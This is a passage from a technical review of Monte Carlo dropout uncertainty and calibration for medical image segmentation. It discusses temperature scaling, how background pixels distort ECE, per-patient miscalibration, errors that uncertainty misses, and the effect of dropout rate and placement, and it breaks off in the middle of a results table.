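Temperature scaling is the usual way to calibrate a trained network. It divides the raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident by moving its probabilities towards an even split. Practitioners choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set.

Laves and colleagues divide the raw scores from each Monte Carlo dropout pass by a constant before averaging across passes. They tested this with 25 passes per image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, the scaling reduced one network's ECE from 24.6% to 1.9% and its UCE from 30.3% to 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, another network had an ECE of 0.5% but a UCE of 5.3% after scaling.

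In the 2020 paper, temperature scaling moved the two scores in opposite directions on photographs of house numbers. It lowered the class-averaged ECE from 2.4% to 1.5% for one network and from 2.9% to 2.1% for another, but raised the class-averaged UCE from 2.1% to 3.5% and from 2.5% to 5.1%. Both networks were already well calibrated, and Laves and colleagues warn that scaling can make such networks slightly worse.

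Maganti found that temperature scaling did not improve the detection of segmentation errors in retinal vessels. The AUROC for dropout stayed at 0.722, and the ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043, although Maganti reports practically no change in ECE elsewhere in the paper. Maganti fitted the temperature on only four validation images. One part of the training loss also weighted vessel pixels four times as heavily as the background, which pushes probabilities towards "vessel". Temperature scaling cannot undo this shift because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

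Maganti explains the unchanged AUROC by noting that temperature scaling never changes the order of the probabilities. This holds for any score that depends only on the averaged probability, such as two-class entropy, when the scaling is applied to that average, but it does not hold for the variance when the scaling is applied to each pass. Suppose half the passes give one pixel a foreground score of −0.5 relative to the background and half give +0.5, while a second pixel gets 1.5 and 4.5. The variances are 0.015 and 0.007. With a temperature of 2, they become 0.004 and 0.013, making the second pixel the more uncertain one. Scaling each pass flattens the steep middle of the softmax and can therefore change which errors have high variance, for better or worse.

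### How the background lowers the ECE

Adding 9,000 easy background pixels to the example, all correct and with a confidence of 0.999, lowers the ECE from 0.081 to 0.007, although nothing about the tumour has changed. The added pixels fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where they outnumber the 700 overconfident pixels.

*Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) reports a difference of about this size, with an ECE of about 0.020 over the whole image and 0.169 in the lesions. A single temperature could not correct lesion interiors, edges and background together. Varying the temperature across the image reduced the whole-image ECE to 0.0095 and the lesion ECE to 0.081, but calibration was still much worse in the lesions than over the whole image.

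Recent papers deal with the background in several ways. CARD computes its scores only in a region that extends slightly beyond the true object. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) includes only voxels within 15 mm of either the predicted or the true boundary. *DA-Cal* (2026) computes the ECE for each class and averages the results. *BALD-SAM* (2026) keeps all pixels but uses the ECE only to compare methods, not as an absolute measure.

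Restricting the test to the true object also creates a bias. For example, a calibrated network might give 100 pixels a foreground probability of 0.7 and another 300 pixels a probability of 0.3. In the first group 70 pixels are foreground, and in the second 90 are. The network labels those 70 correctly and those 90 wrongly, always with a confidence of 0.7. Its accuracy on the true foreground pixels is only 44%, so it looks badly overconfident even though its probabilities are exactly right. Adding a margin around the object reduces this bias but may not remove it. The margin also leaves out false alarms far from the object. The radiotherapy paper avoids this second problem by including the predicted boundary. A region chosen without the reference label, such as the whole brain, avoids both problems but brings back much of the easy background.

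### Good on average, poor for single patients

Jungo and Reyes showed in 2019 that a network can be well calibrated over a dataset and still be badly calibrated for most of the patients in it. They trained U-Nets on brain tumour scans from 100 patients and tested them on scans from 160 others. For skin lesions, they trained on 2,000 photographs and tested on 600. They compared ordinary softmax outputs, dropout with 20 passes, ensembles and several other methods. For each method, they drew one reliability diagram for all voxels together and one for each subject.

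The diagrams for the whole datasets were close to the diagonal. Those for single subjects often were not.

| | Underconfident subjects | Overconfident subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | about 28% | about 32% |
| Skin lesions | about 46% | about 18% |

Opposite calibration errors in different subjects cancel out when the subjects are pooled. If a network has a confidence of 0.8 everywhere and is right for 95% of one patient's pixels and 65% of another's, with the same number of pixels from each, the pooled accuracy is 80% and the pooled ECE is zero, but each patient's ECE is 0.15. The methods largely agreed on how each subject was miscalibrated, which suggests that switching between them would not have helped much.

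For the ordinary network, the average ECE per subject was about 0.9% on the brain scans and 7.3% on the skin photographs. Jungo and Reyes attribute the lower value partly to the background in brain scans, which was larger even after they masked out everything outside the brain. They also note that both datasets contain fairly large objects, so small lesions might give different results.

Some miscalibration for single patients is unavoidable. If a tumour has a faint rim, and experts include such rims half the time, the best probability for those pixels is 0.5. But in any one patient, the reference includes either the whole rim or none of it, so the observed frequency is 1 or 0. The results of Jungo and Reyes therefore do not show how much a better method could improve calibration for single patients, though they do show that a dataset's ECE is a poor guide to it.

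*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* scores each image separately and then averages, except for the average calibration error. That score weights all confidence bins equally, and in a single image some bins contain so few voxels that their gaps are mostly noise.

### Dropout compared with other ways to calibrate

Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues (*Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation*, 2019) tested whether dropout itself improves calibration on MRI scans of the brain, heart and prostate. They trained U-Nets with cross-entropy or with Dice loss, which directly optimises the overlap between the predicted and reference segmentations. They then made versions with dropout at a rate of 0.5 in the inner layers and averaged the predictions from 50 passes. The ECE was computed over whole scans and, to limit the influence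 of the background, within boxes extending slightly beyond the object.

| Organ and training loss | One network, near the object | Dropout, near the object | One network, whole scan | Dropout, whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, cross-entropy | 8.1% | 13.4% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Brain tumour, Dice loss | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Prostate, cross-entropy | 8.1% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
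| Prostate, Dice loss | 5.7% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Dropout improved calibration in three of the four cases and clearly worsened it in the fourth, the brain network with cross-entropy. The heart results are unreliable because two rows in the published table repeat the brain rows exactly. Ensembles of 50 networks had a lower ECE near the object than dropout in all four cases.

Near the tumour, the Dice-loss network had an ECE five percentage points higher than the cross-entropy network, but including the background of the whole scan reduced the gap to 0.1 points. The results also varied widely, with a 95% interval near the tumour of 2.4% to 23.9% for dropout with Dice loss. The brain networks were trained on 66 patients from one centre and tested on 102 patients from several others, which is a harder test than most.

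In *Post Training Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Networks for Medical Image Segmentation*, Rousseau, Becker and colleagues (2020) compared dropout with corrections that need less computation and leave most of a trained network unchanged. Platt scaling multiplies the raw score by a learned number and adds another. A second method corrects each voxel's score using its neighbours, and a third retrains only the last layer with cross-entropy. The researchers tested these on 285 brain tumour patients from the BraTS dataset and 94 stroke cases from ISLES. The dropout versions used 20 passes, with dropout either at the centre of the network or throughout its second half. Rousseau and colleagues had to retrain the layers after the new dropout, and they kept the best of three learning rates for each model.

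The table gives the ECE over brain voxels for networks trained with cross-entropy or Dice loss from the start.

| Method | BraTS, cross-entropy | BraTS, Dice loss | ISLES, cross-entropy | ISLES, Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 1.25% | 1.09% | 4.17% | 2.25% |
| Retraining the last layer | 1.27% | 1.03% | 1.81% | 2.19% |
| Dropout, centre | 1.18% | 1.31% | 1.69% | 2.31% |
| Dropout, second half | 1.23% | 1.25% | 1.71% | 2.31% |

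Dropout did best with cross-entropy and worst with Dice loss, but most differences are small. The exception is Platt scaling on the stroke scans, where the cross-entropy network's average Dice score was 0.20 after scaling, compared with about 0.46 with dropout. Platt scaling can lower the score because it adds a constant that moves the point at which a voxel becomes foreground, whereas temperature scaling keeps that point fixed.

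None of the methods solved the problem that Jungo and Reyes had found. Average calibration improved, but the spread between subjects stayed about the same, and predictions for some patients remained clearly over- or underconfident. This is expected from a correction that treats all patients alike, because lowering confidence everywhere improves calibration for patients whose predictions are overconfident and worsens it for those whose predictions are underconfident.

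A good average calibration score can also hide a failure in one part of an object. Wong and colleagues warn that when some classes are much rarer than others, a score for the whole scan may not reveal such failures at all.

### Scores that use the position of the errors

An ordinary calibration score depends on each pixel's uncertainty and error, but not on its position in the image. Zeevi and colleagues designed three scores that do depend on position. Two of them also use the errors, but boundary uncertainty concentration, described earlier, does not.

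Boundary-aware ECE groups voxels by their distance from the true boundary instead of by confidence. In each band of distances, it compares the average uncertainty with the error rate:

BA-ECE = Σ weight of band × |average uncertainty − error rate|.

Bands closer to the boundary have larger weights. The measure shows whether the overall level of uncertainty is right at each distance, which whole-image ECE does not. But it doesn't test whether uncertainty separates wrong voxels from correct ones within a band. If 20% of the voxels next to the boundary are wrong and every voxel there has an uncertainty of 0.2, the gap is zero, but the map doesn't help anyone find the errors. The uncertainty maps for Saumya B's brain slices failed this way at the tumour edge.

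SPACE, the spatially-aware calibration error, blurs the uncertainty map U and the error map E with the same bell-shaped filter G and takes the average absolute difference:

SPACE = average of |G∗U − G∗E|, where ∗ means "blurred with".

Blurring gives credit to uncertainty a voxel or two away from an error. The score also depends strongly on the total amount of uncertainty. Blurring hardly changes an image's average, so SPACE is always at least the difference between the average uncertainty and the error rate. An empty map has a score equal to the error rate, so any map whose average uncertainty is more than twice the error rate scores worse than an empty one, however well it ranks the errors.

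Zeevi and colleagues tested the scores on the two dropout maps for each of 36 prostate scans. One map used adaptive dropout rates from their own method, Rate-In, and the other used a high fixed rate. They counted how often each score rated the Rate-In map better.

| Score | Preferred the Rate-In map |
|---|---|
| SPACE | 95.8% |
| Boundary uncertainty concentration | 91.7% |
| Boundary-aware ECE | 89.6% |
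| ECE | 83.3% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 75.0% |
| AUROC | 72.9% |
| PAvPU, patch size 5 | 68.8% |
| PAvPU, patch size 11 | 33.3% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which 36 comparisons cannot produce, so there were probably 48 comparisons. If so, the Rate-In map scored better on boundary-aware ECE in 43 of them and on ordinary ECE in 40.

A more basic weakness of the test is that Zeevi and colleagues decided in advance that their own method's map was better because it concentrates uncertainty at boundaries. A score that rewards uncertainty at boundaries will match their judgment almost by definition. The test did not measure whether either map helps a user find more errors. AUROC does measure that, and it was almost the same for both maps. The Rate-In map may also have done better on SPACE simply because the high dropout rate produced too much uncertainty overall.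 That would be a real calibration problem, but simple rescaling might fix it.

The 2026 paper on post hoc calibration also uses boundary-aware ECE, reporting it alongside ordinary ECE partly because crowded confidence bins can dominate the ordinary version.

### Calibrating the variance in a regression task

It is easier to see what calibrating a dropout variance involves in regression, because the variance and the error are on comparable scales. If a network predicts a number with mean m and standard deviation s, and its errors are normally distributed, the true value should lie within 1.28 s of m about 80% of the time.

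Bharadwaj, de Bruin and Jakobi (2026), in *Confidence-guided cryo-EM map optimisation with LocScale-2.0*, used dropout in a network that sharpens three-dimensional density maps of proteins and other large molecules from electron microscopy. Repeated dropout passes give a mean and a standard deviation for every voxel. They compared the mean with a baseline map made from the experimental data. The raw standard deviations were systematically smaller than the differences between the two maps, so intervals based on them would have been too narrow.

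The variance over passes is expected to understate the error because it leaves out noise in the data and mistakes that all the passes share. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the predicted standard deviations with isotonic regression on 11 maps that the network had not trained on, converting each value into the typical size of the error at voxels with that value.

The background problem arises here too, because most voxels in such a map contain little or no signal and have very low variance. Including them would have made the corrected uncertainties too small, so the group left out every voxel with a variance below 0.005. This also excluded some faint but real parts of the molecules, where the calibration is less reliable. The group advises users to display only densities above a certain level when relying on the confidence scores.

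The corrected values may still be somewhat too small for the way the software uses them. The regression predicts the average absolute error, but the confidence score treats the result as a standard deviation. For normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is only 80% of the standard deviation, so the paper's "central 80% interval" would contain about 69% of the true values. Multiplying the corrected values by 1.25 would fix this. The baseline is also imperfect, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, because it inherits errors from the experiment. Some of the differences treated as mistakes in the calibration may therefore be places where the network improved on the data.

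## Which errors does the variance miss?

The variance misses an error when all the passes agree on the wrong answer. In the prostate scans of van Lente and colleagues, up to 30% of the wrong predictions had an uncertainty value of 0.10 or less. Studies have also found low uncertainty on objects that the network mistakes for something else, on small or rare structures, and on images unlike the training data. Where experts disagree about the correct label, uncertainty may be high but cannot show which pixels will count as errors.

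### Errors that every pass makes

*Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) shows a photograph of a skin lesion for which the network is very certain of an incorrect mask. On two other photographs, the uncertainty lies near the edge, where the mask is wrong. Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues attribute the confident error to bias, a systematic difference between the network's output and the truth, and note that uncertainty can be expected to follow errors only when this bias is small.

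Maganti found the same problem on retinal images, where a network sometimes mistook bright reflections and spots for blood vessels. The network was usually confident in these errors, and neither dropout nor test-time augmentation reliably caught them. Maganti considers such errors the most dangerous kind for clinical use. Dropout did better on vessels less than two pixels wide, which the network sometimes missed. Its uncertainty rose there, though less consistently than the uncertainty from test-time augmentation.

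Reflections that the whole network mistakes for vessels are hard to catch because the thinned networks share its weights and tend to make the same mistake. The training loss can also make confident errors more common. *Automatic segmentation with detection of local segmentation failures in cardiac MRI* reports that uncertainty maps consistently caught fewer failures in networks trained with a Dice loss than in those trained with cross-entropy.

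### Two networks with the same AUROC

Wong and colleagues looked for confident errors in brain tumour segmentation, using 126 test patients from the public BraTS21 collection. They compared two networks, each with 20 passes and a dropout rate of 0.2. The first, SegResNet, was a published network to which they added dropout after training. They trained the second, UNet-Res, themselves, with dropout.

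The scores covered three overlapping regions: the whole tumour, its core, and the enhancing tumour, which brightens on the scan after an injection of contrast agent. Clinicians use the enhancing part to judge whether treatment is working.

| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.853 | 0.885 |
| Dice, tumour core | 0.918 | 0.756 |
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
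| Mean entropy, whole tumour | 0.296 | 0.113 |
| Mean entropy, tumour core | 0.277 | 0.269 |
| Mean entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |
| AUROC for errors, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| AUROC for errors, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.969 |

UNet-Res was much worse than SegResNet at segmenting the enhancing tumour, but its entropy there was only a sixth of SegResNet's. Its entropy stayed near zero for good and bad segmentations alike, even when the Dice score was below 0.6, whereas SegResNet's entropy rose as the Dice score fell. This difference does not show up in the AUROCs, which are similar for both networks.

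SegResNet may have been trained on some of the test scans. It scores 0.918 on the enhancing tumour, far above the 0.79 that its developers report for their own validation scans. Wong and colleagues say that no test data leaked into the training of either network, but BraTS21 reuses scans from earlier editions of the collection, and SegResNet's developers used one of those editions. Any such overlap would not affect the results for UNet-Res.

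### An impossible calibration error

Wong and colleagues also report an expected calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour, which they treat as strong evidence of a dangerous failure. They used 20 bins and compared the predicted probability with the share of voxels that were enhancing tumour. They describe the resulting curve as flat, with a share of about 0.40 at every predicted probability.

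A curve with a true share of 0.40 in every bin cannot give an ECE of 0.915. The largest possible gap is 0.60, for voxels with a predicted probability of 1. The ECE is an average of the gaps, so it cannot exceed 0.60.

The choice of voxels explains part of the conflict. To leave out the background, the group kept only voxels that had a predicted probability above 0.1 or were truly enhancing tumour. Every voxel kept with a lower probability is therefore tumour, so in the two lowest bins the observed tumour share must be 1 and the gap between it and the predicted probability must be at least 0.9.

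This rule penalises even a perfectly calibrated network, as does a test restricted to the true object. Suppose such a network gives 10,000 voxels a tumour probability of 0.05, and 500 of them are tumour. It gives another 1,000 voxels a probability of 0.9, and 900 of them are tumour. The rule keeps all 1,000 voxels from the second group but only the 500 tumour voxels from the first, so the ECE is 0.32 instead of 0.

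The lowest bins could raise the ECE to 0.915 only if they held at least 79% of the evaluated voxels, assuming the gap is at most 0.60 in the other bins. The network would then have given a probability below 0.1 to at least 79% of the enhancing tumour, but a Dice score of 0.714 requires the mask to cover at least 56% of it. The flat curve is also inconsistent with the Dice score, which cannot exceed 0.57 if only 40% of the voxels in the predicted mask are tumour.

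These limits apply to pooled voxels, whereas 0.714 is an average over patients. A few large, badly segmented tumours could make the pooled and average values differ, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference because the Dice scores had a standard deviation of only 0.12.

The ECE, the curve and the Dice score therefore probably do not describe the same predictions. The calibration code may have compared the enhancing-tumour labels with the wrong output of the network. An output close to zero over most of the enhancing tumour would produce a very high ECE and a very low entropy, so the entropy of 0.054 may be wrong too. Wong and colleagues checked their result by varying the cut-off between 0.05 and 0.30, and the ECE stayed between 0.888 and 0.948. But every cut-off kept all the true tumour voxels, so this check could not reveal such a mismatch.

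The study still supports a weaker conclusion, that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful warning. The best evidence comes from the whole tumour, where UNet-Res had a much more plausible ECE of 0.091. In one patient, its Dice score was only 0.552. The average entropy was 0.179, about three times that of a patient it was confident about, but most of it lay away from the main error. SegResNet did better on a patient with several separate tumours, with a Dice score of 0.655 and an entropy of 0.393 that was concentrated around the errors. These are single cases, but they don't depend on the doubtful ECE.

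SegResNet's entropy also helped identify patients with worse segmentations. The quarter of patients with the highest entropy had a median whole-tumour Dice score of 0.835, compared with 0.925 for the quarter with the lowest.

### How a high AUROC can hide a failure

The AUROC over a whole scan mostly compares wrong voxels with easy background voxels, so an error can rank above nearly all correct voxels and still have an uncertainty too low to notice.

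| Group of voxels | Number | Entropy of each voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Background, right | 960,000 | 0.001 |
| Other tumour and its surroundings, right | 30,000 | 0.10 |
| Other tumour and its surroundings, wrong | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| Enhancing tumour, right | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| Enhancing tumour, wrong | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The AUROC for detecting errors from entropy is 0.99 over the whole scan but 0.5 inside the enhancing tumour, because right and wrong voxels there have the same entropy. A reviewer who looks at every voxel with an entropy above 0.2 finds all 4,000 errors outside the enhancing tumour and none of the 1,000 errors inside it.

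Those 1,000 errors hardly lower the AUROC because they still rank above the 960,000 background voxels. Even if they were the only errors in the scan, the AUROC would be 0.97, about the value Wong and colleagues measured.

Small groups of errors also have little effect on the AUROC. If the errors are divided into groups and each group is compared with all correct voxels, the AUROC over all voxels is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by the number of errors in each. When a network misses a lesion of five voxels and makes 5,000 errors in all, the lesion accounts for 0.1% of the errors and can change the AUROC by at most 0.001.

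Maganti and Gowda found that, in real images, the AUROC was lower in a band around the object's edge than over the whole image for all nine of their combinations of dataset and network. It was often lower still for thin structures. They recommend that researchers report results for these regions separately.

### Small lesions

Multiple sclerosis leaves many small lesions in the brain, and doctors follow the disease partly by counting them. *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (Nair, Precup and colleagues, 2018) tested whether dropout uncertainty helps to find errors in detecting these lesions. The study used data from 1,064 patients at many hospitals, with 10 passes on each test scan. Small lesions, of 3 to 10 voxels, made up 40% of all lesions.

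The network made most of its detection errors on small lesions, which also had the highest uncertainty. Removing even the most uncertain 2% of lesions improved the results for the rest. The whole gain came from small lesions, while results for medium and large ones got slightly worse because the network made few mistakes on them and the filter mostly removed correct detections. *Exploring uncertainty measures in deep networks for Multiple sclerosis lesion detection* (2020), the journal version, also reports that uncertainty was highest in small lesions and at lesion edges, which is where human raters disagree.

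This is good evidence that uncertainty can expose errors on small structures, but the way Nair and colleagues calculated lesion uncertainty favours that result. They added up the logarithms of the uncertainties of a lesion's voxels. These logarithms are normally negative, so each additional voxel lowers the score. If every voxel has an uncertainty of 0.5, a lesion of 5 voxels scores −3.5 and one of 50 voxels scores −34.7, so the small lesion counts as more uncertain. Nair and colleagues see this as reasonable, because a large lesion contains more evidence that it is real.

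The method sums uncertainty only within detected lesions, so it also cannot flag a lesion that the network misses completely. A voxel map could still show a faint bright spot there if some passes detected the lesion. If none did, the area would look like healthy tissue.

The variance across passes was very small in this study, even along lesion edges, where entropy and mutual information were clearly higher. When summed over the voxels of each lesion, however, the measures tended to rank the lesions in the same order.

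Later work suggests that comparing whole lesions works better than summing or averaging voxel uncertainty. *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales* (2023) measured how much the predicted structures differed from one another in scans from 444 patients with multiple sclerosis. These differences captured errors at the lesion and patient levels better than average voxel uncertainty did.

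### Images unlike the training data

Uncertainty does not always rise when the images change. The prostate network of van Lente and colleagues was more uncertain about every volunteer's scan than about any patient's scan, as one would hope. In other tests, networks failed badly with little or no extra uncertainty. Whether uncertainty rises seems to depend on how the images change.

Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, damaged simulated brain scans in eight ways and measured whether dropout could identify the segmentation failures. They trained a U-Net variant with dropout in its deeper layers and ran 30 passes on each of 120 slices containing tumour. They averaged the predictive entropy over each slice and counted the slice as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.65. The table shows the results at medium damage. There were no failures among undamaged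 slices or those damaged by changed brightness or image compression.

| Damage | Mean Dice | AUROC for failed slices |
|---|---|---|
| Changed contrast | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Random noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Blanked-out patches | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

The paper's abstract reports the AUROC only for noise. For four of the six kinds of damage in the table, the AUROC is below 0.5, so the failed slices usually had lower uncertainty than the successful ones. With defocus blur, the failed slice had the lower uncertainty in 89% of the pairs of failed and successful slices.

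The two blur results are based on few failures, since a mean Dice score of 0.948 means that at most 17 of the 120 slices scored below 0.65. Blanked-out patches probably caused more failures. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal suggest that uncertainty responds well to changes in the whole image and less well to local damage. This explanation fits the results for the patches but not those for blur or low resolution, which affect the whole image.

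Tumour size may explain more. A small tumour has a short outline and adds little to the slice's average entropy, so if blur makes it disappear, the average stays low while the Dice score falls to nearly zero. A large tumour has a long, uncertain outline and still gets a good Dice score. The average can therefore rank the slices in the wrong order even if the voxel map is useful within each slice. Blanked-out patches are a harder problem, because the passes give similar predictions where there is no signal.

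Real scans from different hospitals give a milder result. In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, Le, Tran and Le (2026) trained each network on one of two collections of brain tumour scans and tested it on both. They counted the worst fifth of the segmentations in each test as failures. The average entropy inside the predicted tumour identified these failures with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.905 when the training and test scans came from the same collection, and 0.807 and 0.760 when they came from different collections.

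Le and colleagues also replaced some of the network's internal statistics for each scan with those from training scans, then measured how much the predicted mask changed. The size of this change identified failures across collections better than entropy did, with AUROCs of 0.893 and 0.842. Some unreliable masks therefore had low entropy but changed easily when the network processed the scan as if it came from elsewhere. The entropy came from a single pass of an ordinary network, so the study is only indirect evidence about dropout. The confidence intervals were also wide, 0.62 to 0.88 for the lowest result.

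In object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects, uncertainty measured with dropout can rise sharply in one network and hardly at all in another, even when both lose similar amounts of accuracy. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) took detectors trained on photographs and tested them on other kinds of image, such as tattoos. On tattoos, Faster R-CNN lost about 76% of its accuracy, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETR lost about 69%, but its entropy hardly rose. The paper's main method, which skips whole layers at random instead of dropping units, performed about the same as dropout on the changed images.

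### Labels that experts dispute

Czolbe and colleagues tested how uncertainty relates to disagreement between experts, using lung scans in which four radiologists had marked suspicious tissue. They compared an ordinary U-Net, an ensemble, dropout and a probabilistic U-Net, which is designed to produce several plausible masks, and averaged 16 outputs for each of the last three. In all four models, the median entropy was below 0.1 bits where the radiologists agreed and above 0.7 where they did not. Entropy differed little between three-to-one and two-to-two splits.

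High entropy therefore often marks tissue that experts find ambiguous, though the variance may be low there, as at pixel A in the first table. The models also trained on labels from several radiologists. Czolbe and colleagues point out that with only one annotation per image, a model cannot detect that experts disagree. A network that has learned one annotator's habits may then be confident about a boundary that another expert would draw elsewhere.

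Czolbe and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose which images to label next. They started with 50 images and repeatedly added the 25 with the highest total entropy. The models learned more slowly than with randomly chosen images. On the lung scans, the radiologists often disagreed about the selected images, so the new labels contradicted one another.

Maganti and Gowda studied retinal images labelled by two observers, who disagreed on 5.28% of the pixels. Of these disputed pixels, 91.7% lay within two pixels of a vessel's edge. The mutual information of the dropout passes predicted where the observers would disagree, with an AUROC of 0.813. But among the disputed pixels, every uncertainty score was close to chance at finding the network's errors.

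Some of this is unavoidable because there are only two classes. On a pixel where the two observers disagree, the network's label matches exactly one of theirs. Switching the reference from one observer to the other therefore turns every error on these pixels into a correct label, and vice versa. An AUROC of 0.6 against the first observer becomes 0.4 against the second, and the average over the two is exactly 0.5 for any score.

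When Maganti and Gowda kept only the pixels on which both observers agreed, most of the weakness at edges and on thin vessels remained.

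## How much does the answer depend on dropout settings, the uncertainty score and the training loss?

The studies so far tested networks with dropout rates from about 0.1 to 0.5 and differed in which layers had dropout, the number of passes, the uncertainty score and the training loss. Most of these choices change the size of the uncertainty more than which pixels rank highest, and the main exception is the training loss. The number of passes also matters when comparing pixels with similar variances.

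### Dropout rate and placement

The same dropout rate disturbs narrow layers more than wide ones. Suppose a unit adds up K channels that contribute equally. Dropout removes each channel with probability r and enlarges the rest by 1/(1 − r) to keep the average the same. The standard deviation of the sum, relative to its mean, is then

√( r / ((1 − r)K) ).

At a dropout rate of 0.5, the random variation in a sum over equally contributing channels has a relative standard deviation of 12.5% for 64 channels and 3.1% for 1,024, the widths of the outermost and deepest layers of a standard U-Net. Noise from all the dropout layers accumulates through the network, so a high rate in every layer prevents it from learning well. Most networks therefore use dropout in only some layers, often the deep, wide ones.

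The placement of dropout also determines what can vary between passes. In a U-Net that halves its resolution four times, one position in the deepest layer covers 16 × 16 pixels of the image, so removing a channel there can change the prediction over a whole region. Dropout just before the output only reweights features the network has already computed, so if the deeper layers did not respond to a lesion, the passes are unlikely to disagree about it.

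The dropout rate mostly sets the scale of the variance. When dropout acts only before the output layer, the rate enters the variance of the raw scores as a factor common to all pixels. If the noise from dropout is small, changing the rate of a trained network multiplies every variance by about the same number, so the ranking of pixels by variance stays the same. Training with a different rate produces different weights, which can change the ranking.

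Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020) compared four dropout strategies in *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*. They trained U-Nets on 100 patients, tested them on 160 others, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probability.

| Dropout strategy | Whole tumour: ECE | Overlap | Dice | Tumour core: ECE | Overlap | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
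| 0.05 after every convolution | 1.02% | 0.433 | 0.869 | 0.81% | 0.410 | 0.765 |
| 0.5 at every change of resolution | 1.01% | 0.432 | 0.874 | 1.06% | 0.409 | 0.716 |
| 0.5 at the two deepest changes only | 0.92% | 0.435 | 0.881 | 0.83% | 0.410 | 0.769 |
| Rates learned in training | 0.95% | 0.431 | 0.877 | 0.79% | 0.422 | 0.778 |

The uncertainty-error overlap hardly depended on the dropout strategy, while the Dice score and the calibration error varied more. Heavy dropout lowered the Dice score on the tumour core by about 0.05. Jungo and colleagues write that the moderate strategy, with dropout at the two deepest changes, did better than both lighter and heavier dropout on all measures, but in their table this holds only for the whole tumour. Light dropout everywhere gave a lower calibration error on the core and a slightly better Dice score on the enhancing tumour (0.693 against 0.690).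 They conclude that the best strategy is hard to find. Because they measured entropy rather than variance, the study does not show how much dropout placement affects the variance.

The benefit of running stochastic passes also depended on the dropout setting. Switching from one ordinary pass to many stochastic ones lowered the whole-tumour ECE from 1.61% to 1.01% for the network with heavy dropout, but only from 0.94% to 0.92% for the one with moderate dropout.

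### Learning the rate

Concrete dropout, the method that Gal and colleagues proposed in 2017, learns the rate together with the weights. The obstacle is that training works by following the slope of the loss. A mask value is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the rate usually leaves it as it was, so there is no slope to follow. Concrete dropout replaces the on/off choice with a number between 0 and 1:

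z = σ( [log(r / (1 − r)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / t ).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function, and t is a small constant such as 0.1. The network multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z. With a dropout rate r of 0.2, u = 0.5 gives z ≈ 0 and keeps the unit, u = 0.9 gives z ≈ 1 and removes it, and u = 0.81 gives z ≈ 0.65 and removes about two thirds of its signal. Because z changes smoothly with r, the optimiser can adjust the rate.

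The partly removed units make the slope slightly wrong for true on/off dropout. In *Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Boluki, Ardywibowo and colleagues (2020) kept the on/off masks and avoided this bias by comparing the loss under pairs of random masks to estimate the slope. They tested the method on CamVid, a small dataset of street scenes, with dropout in 15 middle layers of a network.

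| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Mean PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, fixed rate of 0.2 | 87.8% | 54.4% | 84.4% |
| Concrete dropout | 88.6% | 56.0% | 83.8% |
| Learnable Bernoulli dropout | 89.2% | 60.4% | 85.2% |

Boluki and colleagues conclude that learned dropout rates generally improve the uncertainty, but Concrete dropout had a lower PAvPU than the fixed rate. Their own method raised PAvPU by 0.8 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. A more accurate network tends to get a higher PAvPU even if its uncertainty is no better, so the comparison is weak evidence of better error detection, though it shows more clearly that segmentation improved.

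### Choosing the rate for each image

A learned dropout rate stays fixed after training. *Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) instead sets the rate at test time for each layer and image, without labels. It treats dropout as noise in a communication channel and limits how much information that noise may destroy.

1. Give every layer a starting rate, and fix a target for the information loss.
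2. Apply dropout to the first layer's output.
3. Estimate the mutual information between the activations before and after dropout, and subtract it from its value without dropout. The result is the information loss.
4. Lower the rate if the loss is above the target, and raise it otherwise.
5. Repeat until the loss is within 0.01 of the target, or for at most 30 rounds, then move to the next layer.
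6. Run the usual 30 passes with the chosen rates.

In a U-Net, the layers of the decoder (the second half, which restores the resolution) lost about 40% of their information when the dropout rate rose from 5% to 20%. The first half lost much less, so Rate-In gives the decoder lower rates.

Zeevi and colleagues compared Rate-In with the best of three simpler schemes, one of which was a constant rate. They used the same number as the target information loss for Rate-In and as the dropout rate for the others. The table gives the ECE in thousandths.

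| Structure | Rate-In, 1% | Simpler scheme, 1% | Rate-In, 10% | Simpler scheme, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
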